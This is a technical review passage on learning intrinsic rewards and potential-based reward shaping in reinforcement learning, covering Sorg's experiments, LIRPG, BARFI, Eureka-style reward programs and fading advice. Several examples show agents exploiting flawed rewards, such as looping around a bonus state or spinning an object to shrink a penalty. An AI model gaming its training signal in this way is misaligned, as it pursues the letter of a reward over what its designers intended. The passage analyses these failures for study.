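The main objection is based on that restriction. A reward that compensates for a limit helps only to the extent that the learner has that limit. In the planning experiment, the gain was gone at depth 8. If a designer deepened the bird's planning to eight steps but kept the recency bonus from a shallower version, the bonus could not help, because the true reward is already optimal at that depth, and any detour it still caused would reduce the true reward the bird collects.

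Sorg's thesis contains a case where the loss is severe. A Q-learning agent can eat worms, which are easy to find and worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish worth 1. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, and the best reward gives a large bonus for worms and a large penalty for fish. At 26,000 steps, the best reward instead gives a penalty for worms and a bonus for fish.

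The reward for 25,000 steps thus reverses the designer's preference. This does no harm within that lifetime, because it keeps the agent from spending time on a skill it would not live long enough to benefit from. If the agent lives longer, it keeps eating worms while an agent with the 26,000-step reward overtakes it. More training does not correct the error, because avoiding fish is optimal for the reward it learns from. By contrast, the reward for longer lives leads the agent to take up fishing at lifetimes below the roughly 40,000 steps needed with the best version of the true reward.

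A reward can also have such a fault without the results showing it. Sorg and colleagues' last experiment uses the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line at height 0.5. The true reward is −1 per step until it succeeds. Over 50 episodes, a reward of about h − 0.1, where h is the height of the tip, worked better than the true reward at all but the coarsest resolution of the learner's value estimates. But this reward is positive whenever h is above about 0.1, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. A more skilful agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore collect more reward the longer it put off finishing.

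Not every reward of this sort persists after it stops being useful. In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues penalized the bird for visiting places where its model predicted badly. One experiment had a dark room whose two squares the bird could not tell apart, and the other had a fan that blew the bird back.

| World | True reward | Reward learned in the dark-room world | Reward learned in the fan world | Best agent that avoids the trouble spot |
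|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0896 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0335 | 0.0782 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The figures are true reward per step. Each learned reward worked almost as well in the other world, where the learner had the same kind of limit. The penalty also depends on the learner's errors, so it would mostly disappear if the model became accurate. The recency bonus and the penalty for fish are not tied in this way to the limits they compensate for. Experiments in these small worlds cannot show how far a reward depends on the learner used in the search.

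None of these comparisons count the computing time needed to search for a better reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, included it by giving agents a fixed amount of computing time per decision. An agent could use all of that time to plan with the true reward, or plan less deeply and use the rest to improve its training reward while acting. In a small foraging world, improving the reward worked better when agents had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning with the true reward did better, and it was optimal at a depth of 11.

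In Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on the standard board, none of the tested agents came near such a depth. Agents that kept adjusting their reward won more often than conventional agents with the same computing time, but all the agents played against the same fixed opponent.

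## How an intrinsic reward is learned from the true return

The exhaustive search that found the reward for opening boxes doesn't work when the reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters. The outer loop then needs a direction in which to change them. Researchers have computed that direction by differentiating through a single policy update, or at the point where the policy has stopped changing. A third approach, prominent since 2023, has a language model write rewards as short programs and keeps the programs whose agents score best.

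### Differentiating through one policy update

A policy-gradient learner stores its policy as a set of numbers θ, usually the weights of a neural network. It adjusts θ to make each action it took more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. On average, this moves θ along the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which that return rises fastest.

LIRPG, a 2018 algorithm from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adds a second network to such a learner. This network has its own parameters η and computes an intrinsic reward r_η(s, a) for every state and action. Each round consists of two updates:

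Policy: θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_train(θ)

Reward: η′ = η + β ∇_η J_true(θ′)

J_true(θ) is the expected true return of the policy θ. J_train(θ) is its expected return when each step gives the true reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward. The step sizes are α and β, and ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to θ.

The parameters η do not appear in the true return. They affect it only by changing the policy update, so the chain rule splits the second gradient into two factors:

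∇_η J_true(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_true(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

The factor ∇_θ′ J_true(θ′) is an ordinary policy gradient, computed from true rewards alone. The factor ∇_η θ′ measures how the updated policy would have differed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. Neither the old policy nor the true rewards depend on η, so only the intrinsic part of the update contributes:

∇_η θ′ = αλ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i)

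Estimating the policy gradient at θ′ would normally require a new episode with the updated policy. LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the mismatch using the ratio of each action's probabilities under the new and old policies.

A corridor with a single decision illustrates both updates. Suppose an agent that walks away from S always continues to G, and that it walks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its true return is 0.6 + 0.21p. Let the intrinsic reward be η for walking, with λ = 1. The policy update then adds αp(1 − p)(0.21 + η) to θ. With η = 1, this step is 5.8 times as large as with η = 0, so the agent learns much faster to walk. The reward update raises η in every round, because a higher p always increases the true return. These increases shrink as p approaches 1 but never stop. The true return therefore determines the direction in which η changes, but not how large η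 eventually becomes.

The sign also depends on what the agent does later in the corridor. An agent that usually turns back at C1, as the ε-greedy agent did, gets about 0.48 from walking and 0.6 from leaving. LIRPG would lower η for this agent, because it looks only one update ahead.

LIRPG normally keeps the true reward in the training signal, but this does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In the Atari experiments, the researchers limited the intrinsic reward to between −1 and 1 and tried values of λ from 0.003 to 0.05. With their discount factor of 0.99, a constant intrinsic reward of 1 adds 100λ to the return, or between 0.3 and 5. They also clipped the true reward to at most 1 per step, so the accumulated intrinsic reward could outweigh the reward for scoring. In the simulated robot experiments, they set λ to 1 and multiplied the true reward by 0.01.

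The Atari tests covered 15 games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. The agent with the learned reward did better than the same learner without it on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine. On 13 games, it also did better than an agent given a constant bonus for staying alive. For each game, the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another new parameter and reported the best results. The standard learner kept its default settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

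The robot tests used five walking and running tasks from the MuJoCo simulator. The researchers made the true reward sparse by giving it only every 20 steps. They did not tune the settings for each task and averaged the results of ten runs of a million steps each. The learned reward improved performance in four tasks and reduced it in the fifth, Ant.

They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, so the true reward influenced the policy only through the outer loop's changes to the intrinsic reward. Compared with training on both rewards, performance was similar in three tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. Bahrpeyma distinguishes such reward replacement from additive shaping, in which the learner still receives the true reward.

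In the later *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) also train the policy on intrinsic reward alone. Their intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of events, such as eating an apple or picking up a weapon. They compute the policy gradient once with true rewards and once with intrinsic rewards, then adjust the weights to reduce the angle between the two gradients. They report that, on three small grid worlds and on MuJoCo tasks, their method learned faster and reached higher true return than the methods they compared it with.

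Wang and colleagues argue that aligning the gradients achieves policy invariance, because two learners with identical gradients end up with the same policy. But their derivation covers only one update from the current policy, and gradients that match at that policy can differ at others. In the corridor with a single decision, any positive reward for walking gives a gradient in the same direction as the true reward's. If the agent can also turn around at C1, the same reward makes walking back and forth optimal when the agent trains on it alone.

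### Differentiating at a converged policy

An outer loop could account for the intrinsic reward's effect over many policy updates by differentiating through all of them, but this takes memory and computing time that grow with the number of updates. BARFI, the algorithm introduced in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), avoids this growth by assuming that the inner loop has converged.

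Let Δ(θ, η) be the expected update to the policy θ under the reward with parameters η. At a converged policy θ\*(η), this update is zero:

Δ(θ\*(η), η) = 0

The condition holds for every η. If η changes slightly, θ\* must therefore move by just enough to keep the update at zero:

A + H · dθ\*/dη = 0, where A = ∂Δ/∂η and H = ∂Δ/∂θ

Solving for dθ\*/dη and applying the chain rule gives the gradient for the outer loop:

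dJ_true/dη = −∇_θ J_true · H⁻¹ · A

A measures how the learner's update changes with the reward, and H measures how the update changes with the policy. Both are evaluated at the converged policy, so they do not depend on how the learner reached it.

This method has trouble when changing the intrinsic reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a property that a designer might want. In the corridor with a single decision, a fully converged agent always walks if 0.21 + η is positive. Raising η from 0 to 0.1 therefore changes neither its policy nor its true return, and the outer loop's gradient is zero. Gupta and colleagues solve this by penalizing large policy parameters or by rewarding randomness. For example, if the agent in the corridor maximizes its return minus 0.05θ², it converges to walking 62% of the time at η = 0 and 67% at η = 0.1. The true return now rises with η, which gives the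 outer loop a usable gradient. However, the inner loop now converges to a policy that is not optimal for the training reward alone.

BARFI starts from a bonus that the designer proposes and learns how to combine it with the true reward:

r_η(s, a) = f(s, a) + w(s) × true reward + v(s) × designer's bonus

The outer loop learns f, w and v. It can remove a harmful bonus by setting v to zero, but it can also reduce w, the weight on the true reward. The true reward is therefore guaranteed to stay in the training signal only if the designer fixes w, as the researchers did in their robot experiment.

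The outer loop can also learn the discount factor the agent uses in training, with a penalty for high discount factors. This favours rewards that show immediately which action is good. At a discount factor of zero, the reward itself has to identify the best action in every state. The true return measures how good the resulting policy is, but not whether the reward would lead to a good policy in another environment.

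Gupta and colleagues also prove that a reward can correct some faults in the learning algorithm. Many policy-gradient learners use a biased update because it needs less data. For any current policy, there is a reward that makes the biased update equal to the unbiased one. Gupta and colleagues construct this reward by multiplying the policy's action value by a correction factor, so it has to change as the policy changes.

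In practice, BARFI only approximates convergence. In the experiments, it made 15 policy updates between reward changes, starting each time from the previous policy and using stored episodes. It also approximated the inverse of H with a short series. All the experiments together used the equivalent of about 15 to 16 years of computing time on a single processor thread.

### Misleading bonuses and the comparison with potentials

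Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with both helpful and misleading bonuses. In cart-pole, the helpful bonus gave the agent 5 for copying the action of a good hand-built controller and −1 for any other action. The misleading bonus reversed both signs. In mountain car, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is 1 for reaching it. One bonus rewarded pushing in the direction of motion, which is a good strategy, and another rewarded speed, which is only partly useful.

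Of the two simpler methods compared with BARFI, one added the bonus directly to the true reward and the other used the bonus as a potential.

| Task and bonus | BARFI | Bonus added directly | Bonus used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, copying the good controller | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
| Cart-pole, doing the opposite | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| Mountain car, pushing with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
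| Mountain car, speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The figures are average true returns, out of a maximum of 500 in cart-pole and 1 in mountain car. With the helpful cart-pole bonus, BARFI did slightly worse than adding the bonus directly. With the misleading bonus, BARFI kept the pole up for most of the episode, while the agent that added the bonus directly failed almost at once.

The results for potentials need careful reading because three of the four bonuses depend on the agent's action, while the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers only potentials that depend on the state. The researchers used γB(s′, a′) − B(s, a), where B is the bonus. When the agent adds up these terms from some step onwards, the later bonuses cancel and −B(s, a) remains. The agent therefore loses 5 when it copies the good controller and gains 1 when it takes any other action. This reverses the designer's advice, which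 explains why the helpful bonus failed and the misleading one gave a perfect score.

The speed bonus depends only on the state, so action-dependence cannot explain its score of 0.00. A likely explanation is that the agent was, on average, still learning from the sparse true reward. In the same work, Gupta and colleagues prove that a state-based potential does not change the expected policy gradient, because the remaining term, −Φ(s), is the same for every action in s. It can only make the updates more or less noisy.

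The result also implies that if LIRPG's outer loop differentiates through expected policy-gradient updates of this basic kind, changing a potential does not affect the true return the loop measures. Any effect of the learned reward on the expected updates must then come from a part that is not potential-based, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that this part preserves the optimal policy. Potentials can still affect learners that estimate future returns from a value function, as the 2018 agents did.

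In a grid world, the designer's bonus created the same kind of loop as the bonus on C1. The true reward was 100 for reaching the goal, and the agent received a bonus of 50 for entering the centre. When the bonus was added directly to the true reward, the agent learned to circle around the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, so entering the centre reduced the agent's reward. A reward that ignored the centre could have led to an equally good route to the goal, and in that case the true return would be no basis for choosing between the two rewards.

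The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The true reward was for moving forward, and the designer's term penalized using the joints. With the usual penalty, all the methods learned. When the penalty was four times as large, only BARFI and a version that differentiates through the whole series of updates made progress on average over 15 trials. BARFI computed its gradients through a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger policies.

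### Searching over reward programs

Both gradient methods need a learner whose updates they can differentiate. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, removed this requirement by having GPT-4, a language model, write rewards as Python programs. Eureka gives the model a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward code. The search then proceeds in rounds:

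1. The language model writes 16 reward programs.
2. A reinforcement learner trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. The designer's task score, such as the success rate, measures each policy.
4. The model receives the best program, with a record of how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new programs.

The researchers ran five searches per environment, each lasting five rounds, for a total of 400 programs. Eureka returns the program with the highest task score.

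The task score stands in for the true return and affects the reward only by determining which reward programs are selected and what feedback the language model receives. The training signal does not have to include the true reward. A program may include a reward for success, or it may use only substitutes, such as the distance between a robot's fingers and an object.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%, even though the learner's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. In further tests, the average normalized score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6% when the language model received only task scores as feedback. Writing 16 programs and then using the results to write 16 more worked better than writing 32 at once.

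For each training run, the researchers saved ten versions of the policy and counted only the one with the highest task score. They did this for every method, so the comparison is even. But a reward can score well even if the learner reaches a good policy and later loses it, so these scores do not show where longer training would lead.

Selection by score can leave flaws in a reward program, as in the example they print. The program rewards a robot hand for turning an object towards a target and keeping a fingertip near it. After several revisions, it also subtracts 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". This penalty is exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) for rotation speeds ω above 0.5, and zero below 0.5. It is therefore largest just above the threshold and almost zero at a speed of 1.5, so the hand can reduce the penalty by spinning the object faster. Selection by task score doesn't favor correcting this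 unless it affects the score.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task score may not capture what people want. In one experiment, they taught a simulated humanoid to run using written human feedback instead of a score. Twenty people compared videos of this agent with videos of one trained on the best reward from the original search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human feedback, which ran slightly slower but with a safer, more stable gait.

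### What has changed since Eureka

The 2018 and 2023 experiments used learners and language models that are now old, and several groups have since modified Eureka or rerun it with newer models. Some of the changes make the search more efficient. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes R\*, which creates a quarter of each batch by inserting part of one stored reward into another, without calling the language model. In LaRes, agents with different rewards share their stored experience, and the system recalculates the reward for each agent. *RF-Agent* (2026) replaces Eureka's rounds with a tree search, while *R²E* (2026) keeps an evolutionary approach.

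More efficient search does not solve the problem of choosing the score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation of Eureka, which can refine a reward but cannot determine what counts as good performance. Two later systems change how the outer loop evaluates the agent. One, a 2025 system for the racing game Gran Turismo, has no task score during the search and uses preferences to filter the candidates before training, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

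The other system, *RDA* (2026), addresses the problem of agents that reach the goal but ignore part of the instruction. It divides the task into subtasks and scores images of the agent's behaviour against each one, which can detect faults that a success rate misses. But the system can revise the list of subtasks during the search, so two rewards may be scored against different subtasks. A new policy can also start from the best previous one, and its score then partly reflects training on earlier rewards.

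*RDA* also reran Eureka with GPT-5 as a comparison. This version's prompt included the success condition and an instruction to give a large reward for meeting it, so the true reward could return to the training signal through the prompt.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a smaller Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates each. An AI agent first built the task environment and the evaluator. Both stayed fixed while the search changed the reward, so the search could not make its own test easier.

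## Potential-based shaping: why it keeps every optimal policy

The outer loops described so far could choose almost any reward, and only the learner's score limited that choice. A designer can instead restrict the form of the bonus so that nothing the outer loop picks can change the optimum. The best-known form with such a guarantee is potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the potential assigned to state s, the bonus for a move from s to s′ is

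F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential, the true reward and the transition probabilities are. They also proved that no other added term guarantees this unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

### The sum that cancels

Suppose the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

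[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After N moves, only two terms remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials stay within fixed limits and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as N grows. The return of an endless path under the training reward is therefore its true return minus Φ(s₀), whichever route the path takes. Averaging over paths gives the same result for every policy π:

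V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here V′ and Q′ are the values under the training reward. From a given start state, potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so it preserves the whole ordering of policies, including which are optimal, in every environment.

In the corridor, suppose Φ(C1) is 0.5 and all other potentials are zero:

| Move | Bonus F | Optimal value, true reward | Optimal value, with F |
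|---|---|---|---|
| S: take the exit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| S: walk to C1 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C1: step back to S | −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| C1: go on to C2 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| C2: step back to C1 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C2: go on to G | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The potential lowers both values at C1 by 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the best action in each cell stays the same. The plain bonus of 0.5 for entering C1 made walking back and forth worth 2.63. With the potential, the agent earns 0.45 on entering C1 and loses 0.5 one step later. Discounted to the time of entry, that loss is also 0.45, so walking back and forth now earns nothing.

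*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another proof, which counts visits to states instead of following paths. The agent earns γΦ each time it arrives in a state and loses Φ each time it leaves. Every visit begins with an arrival, except the one that starts the run. With discounted counts, the arrival and departure terms therefore cancel, except for the loss of Φ from that first visit. The total is minus the average potential of the start state, which no policy can influence.

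Both proofs work only if the γ in the bonus equals the learner's discount factor. If a programmer leaves γ out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a learner whose discount factor is 0.9, walking back and forth has a positive return again. With Φ(C1) = 2 and the other potentials at zero, that return is 2/1.9, or about 1.05, which is more than the 1.01 from going to the goal. An outer loop that also adjusts the learner's discount factor, as BARFI's can, has to change the γ in the bonus to match.

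### What the necessity half rules out

The claim that no other form is safe is easiest to understand when the true reward is zero for every move. Every policy is then optimal, and a safe bonus must keep it so. If the agent can choose its next state, every route out of s must therefore yield the same total bonus, which we can call −Φ(s). An agent that moves from s to s′ and continues from there collects F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which must also equal −Φ(s). Solving for F gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form.

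Any bonus that is not potential-based therefore changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and true reward, though it may be harmless for many others. For example, adding 0.1 to the exit in a corridor with no true rewards would make leaving better than wandering, when the two should be equal. With the actual rewards of 0.6 and 1, the same bonus keeps the goal optimal in the corridor of three moves. A learned reward that is not potential-based may still keep the optimum, but its form doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to check it against the environment and the true reward.

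A designer who knows more about the task can change its reward in more ways without changing the optimal policy. Grześ points out that, for given transition probabilities in a task that never ends, a bonus does not alter the policy if its average over next states is the same constant for every state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. To build such a reward, a designer can pick any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the actions that were optimal under the original reward achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less. This requires already knowing the optimal actions. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies without that knowledge, so an outer loop can search over potentials without first solving the task.

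### Where episodes end

The proof removed the term γ^N Φ(s_N) by letting N grow without limit. In an episode that stops after N moves, the term remains, and the agent's actions affect when and where the episode stops. Grześ shows that the remaining term can change the optimal policy, and that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents the change.

Suppose the exit in the corridor has a potential of 0.3 and the goal has a potential of zero. The two plans then return

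Exit: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 − Φ(S) = 0.87 − Φ(S)

Goal: 0.81 − Φ(S)

Leaving is now optimal, and no choice of potentials for S, C1 and C2 can correct this. The potential at the exit acts as a bonus of 0.27 for leaving. In Grześ's example, one terminal state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

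This does not contradict the theorem. An agent that stayed at the exit forever would receive a bonus of 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03 at every further step. The discounted sum of those bonuses is −0.3, or −0.27 as seen from S, which cancels the 0.27 the agent gained by leaving. If the episode ends at the exit, the agent never receives those negative bonuses and keeps the 0.27.

A learned potential can easily break the requirement that the potential be zero when an episode ends. A neural network also outputs a value for terminal states, and its training doesn't necessarily make that value zero, so the program has to replace it with zero.

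Two similar-looking fixes do not always work. The first, which Grześ had suggested earlier, gives no bonus for the last move. Suppose Φ(S) is 0.5 and the other potentials are zero. Leaving returns 0.6, because the exit is the last move and gets no bonus, while walking to the goal loses 0.5 at the first step and returns 0.31. Under the correct rule, leaving also loses 0.5 and returns 0.1. The second fix gives all terminal states the same potential. Grześ finds this harmless without discounting if every episode ends in one of them, but with γ = 0.9 it rewards finishing early. If both ends of the corridor have a potential of 2, the exit is worth 2.4 and the goal 2.27, before subtracting Φ(S).

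The condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. If the learner counts no reward after the cut, the state where the episode stops needs a potential of zero in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Some learners instead add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. For them, the last bonus should use the state's usual potential, because their estimate is already lower by that amount.

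Even adding the same number to every reward can fail this test. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c per step is equivalent to using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. This does not affect the optimal policy in a task that never ends, but it can in an episodic task, because the potential is not zero at the end. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, the exit is worth 0.4 and the goal 0.27. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, wandering forever is worth 2 and reaching the goal 1.35. An intrinsic reward whose average is not zero can therefore change when it is optimal for the agent to finish, even if the reward does not favour one state over another.

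Grześ also uses the leftover term to guide exploration in R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans as if every poorly explored state led to a very high reward. The planner solves its model completely, so potentials at familiar states do not affect where it explores, however informative they are. Poorly explored states act as endpoints in the plan, so their potentials do not cancel until the states become familiar. Giving the more promising of these states higher potentials directs the agent to them first. Grześ proves that the planner stays optimistic as long as the potentials of poorly explored states are not negative and the true terminal states have a potential of zero once the agent knows them.

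### Potentials that change during training

A search that learns Φ while the agent trains may change a state's potential between the agent's arrival and its departure. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give the rule that keeps the cancellation intact. If Φ_k is the potential function at step k, the bonus for the move from s at step k to s′ at step k + 1 is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

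When the agent arrives in s′ at step k + 1, the rule adds the potential Φ_{k+1}(s′), and it subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves. The total again comes to −Φ₀(s₀). For an agent in state s at step k, shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ_k(s), so the best action stays the best. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge, though some researchers had assumed that an agent could not converge until its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko also ran agents with random potentials that never converged.

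However, the proof is about returns, while a learner chooses actions using estimates that it may have made at different times. Suppose the agent takes the exit while Φ(S) is zero and learns a value of 0.6. Φ(S) then rises to 0.3, and the agent learns that walking to C1 is worth 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51. It now prefers the exit, and will do so until it takes the exit again and corrects its estimate to 0.3. Devlin and Kudenko argue that changes in the order of actions are temporary if the learner stores a separate estimate for every state and action and the usual conditions for convergence hold.

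### Stored experience and neural networks

Many current learners store past moves in a replay buffer and train on each one repeatedly. If the potential changes between uses, the designer has to choose which version to apply to an old move, and a mismatch can recreate the loop that potentials are supposed to remove.

Suppose the learned potential of C1 rises from 0 to 0.5, while the others remain at zero. For every stored move, the program recomputes the bonus using the new potential for the state the agent entered and the old potential for the state it left. Entering C1 now earns 0.45, and leaving it carries no penalty. Under these bonuses, walking back and forth returns 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37, while going to the goal returns 1.26. In Devlin and Kudenko's formula, k counts the agent's steps, but the program uses it to count versions of the potential. If an agent earned 0.45 for entering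 C1, the formula would subtract 0.5 on its next move. The error disappears if the potential stops changing, since the two versions are then identical. It persists if the potential keeps rising or if one copy always lags behind the other.

Computing both terms with the current version avoids the mismatch. At any moment, the learner trains on an ordinary fixed potential, although its value estimates need time to adjust after each change. If the buffer keeps the original bonuses instead, moves out of the same state carry different potentials depending on their age, which is how the agent at S came to prefer the exit. Bahrpeyma finds little direct guidance in existing theory on how changing bonuses interact with replay, with neural networks, or with learners that update one estimate from another.

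Even a fixed potential can change what a limited learner does. Suppose the agent cannot distinguish S from C1, so it has one estimate for "left" and one for "right" across both cells. Its data from these cells contain only exits from S and moves from C1 to C2. With the true reward, it learns 0.6 for left and 0.9 for right, so it walks to the goal. If Φ(C1) is 0.5 and Φ(S) is zero, it learns 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so it exits.

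The subtraction was supposed to affect both actions equally, but here it affected only the one whose data came from C1. If the potential had depended only on what the agent can observe, S and C1 would have had the same potential, and right would still have had the higher value. A neural network usually keeps states at least partly distinct, but it uses the same parameters for all of them, so a change at one state can alter its estimates at others. A potential may make the values easier or harder for such a network to represent, and the invariance proof does not show which.

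### A conversion that did not keep the optimum

Designers often find it easier to name the actions they want to encourage than to assign potentials. Converting these preferences into potentials can also lose some of the information. Suppose an expert gives an encouraged action a potential of 1 in each of two neighbouring states. Without discounting, an agent that moves from one to the other and takes the action in both gets a bonus of 1 − 1 = 0. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that would automatically turn any bounded reward into a potential while keeping the optimal policy.

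Their method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state and action, alongside the agent's ordinary values. If A(s, a) is the expert's advice, the method treats −A as a reward and learns its value under the agent's current policy. For a fixed policy, this value eventually satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

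The left side is the average potential-based bonus, so the agent receives the expert's advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also calculated that the bonus lowers each optimal action value only by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a). If the potentials start at zero, the agent can choose the action with the highest learned value without any correction.

These two results conflict. If the average bonus equals the advice, the agent is in effect training on the true reward plus the advice. With advice of 0.5 for entering C1, the best policy for that sum is to walk back and forth.

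Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the error to subtracting Φ₀, which is correct only for the first state and action. At step t, the bonus lowers an action's value by its current potential, Φ_t(s, a), which can differ between actions. To recover the true ranking, the agent has to add this potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ_t(s, a). In the corridor, walking back and forth has a training value of 2.63 and a potential of −2.63, which sum to its true return of zero. The exit has a potential of zero and keeps its value of 0.6, so the corrected agent takes the exit.

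Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2 × 2 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, while a deliberately bad expert rewarded moves away from it. The 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy over 50 runs, even with more exploration at the start, but the corrected version did.

The 2015 experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only helpful advice. On the 20 × 20 grid, where adding the advice directly had led the agent into a cycle, an agent using the new method learned faster than one without advice, and Behboudian and colleagues reproduced this result. But if the potentials and the agent's values had both converged, the agent would have been training on the same average reward as the agent that learned the cycle. Its good results over 100 episodes therefore do not show that the method kept the optimal policy.

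The correction also removed the benefit of the advice. With a good expert on the small grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the potentials. Positive advice makes the potentials increasingly negative, so the value the agent adds back is lower than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, and this discourages the moves the expert recommended. They then proposed a method that leaves the true reward unchanged and uses the advice only to influence the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training.

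## Annealed and vanishing rewards: whether the optimum returns when the bonus is gone

A designer who plans to remove a bonus does not need it to preserve the intended optimal policies while it lasts. Once the learner trains on the true reward alone, the optimal policies for its training reward are the intended ones again, whatever the bonus encouraged before. Researchers call it *annealing* when the weight of the bonus falls gradually to zero during training.

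That argument covers only the reward, and the learner still has to find the restored optimum. Suppose the designer multiplies the corridor exit's bonus of 0.3 by a weight w. The exit is then worth 0.6 + 0.3w and the goal 0.81, so the goal becomes optimal again when w drops below 0.7. If w falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, this happens after episode 300.

An agent that has already learned the way to the goal will switch to the goal once its estimate for the exit falls below 0.81. For an agent that has found only the exit, that estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but is still its highest. If this agent keeps taking a random action on a tenth of its steps, it reaches the goal in one episode in 7,240, the same rate as an agent that never had the bonus. If the designer also reduces the random actions to zero, the agent may take the exit forever, even though its training reward now equals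 the true reward.

Temporary penalties are riskier than temporary bonuses. An agent that overvalues an action because of a bonus keeps choosing it, so its estimate falls as the bonus does. Suppose instead that the designer temporarily subtracts 0.3 from the reward for walking from S to C1. The agent learns that walking is worth 0.51 and takes the exit. If it no longer explores when the penalty is removed, it never tries walking again and never corrects that estimate.

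### Fading advice on a fixed schedule

Behboudian and colleagues call their method for using advice without changing the reward Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES). The agent learns its action values Q from the true reward alone. Separately, it learns the same Φ as in the 2015 method, so −Φ(s, a) is the discounted advice it expects to collect after taking action a. It then chooses the action with the highest

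Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ depends only on the episode number e:

ξ_e = max(0, 1 − (e − 1)/C)

A larger C makes the advice last longer. When ξ reaches zero, the agent acts on Q alone.

With advice of 0.3 for taking the exit, an agent that knows both routes again switches to the goal when the weight drops below 0.7. But under PIES its estimates are already 0.6 and 0.81, so it has nothing to relearn. Temporary advice against walking to C1 would not directly lower the estimate for walking there either. The agent may still have some relearning to do, because Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is currently following. If the advice makes the agent turn back at C1, Sarsa learns a low value for walking there.

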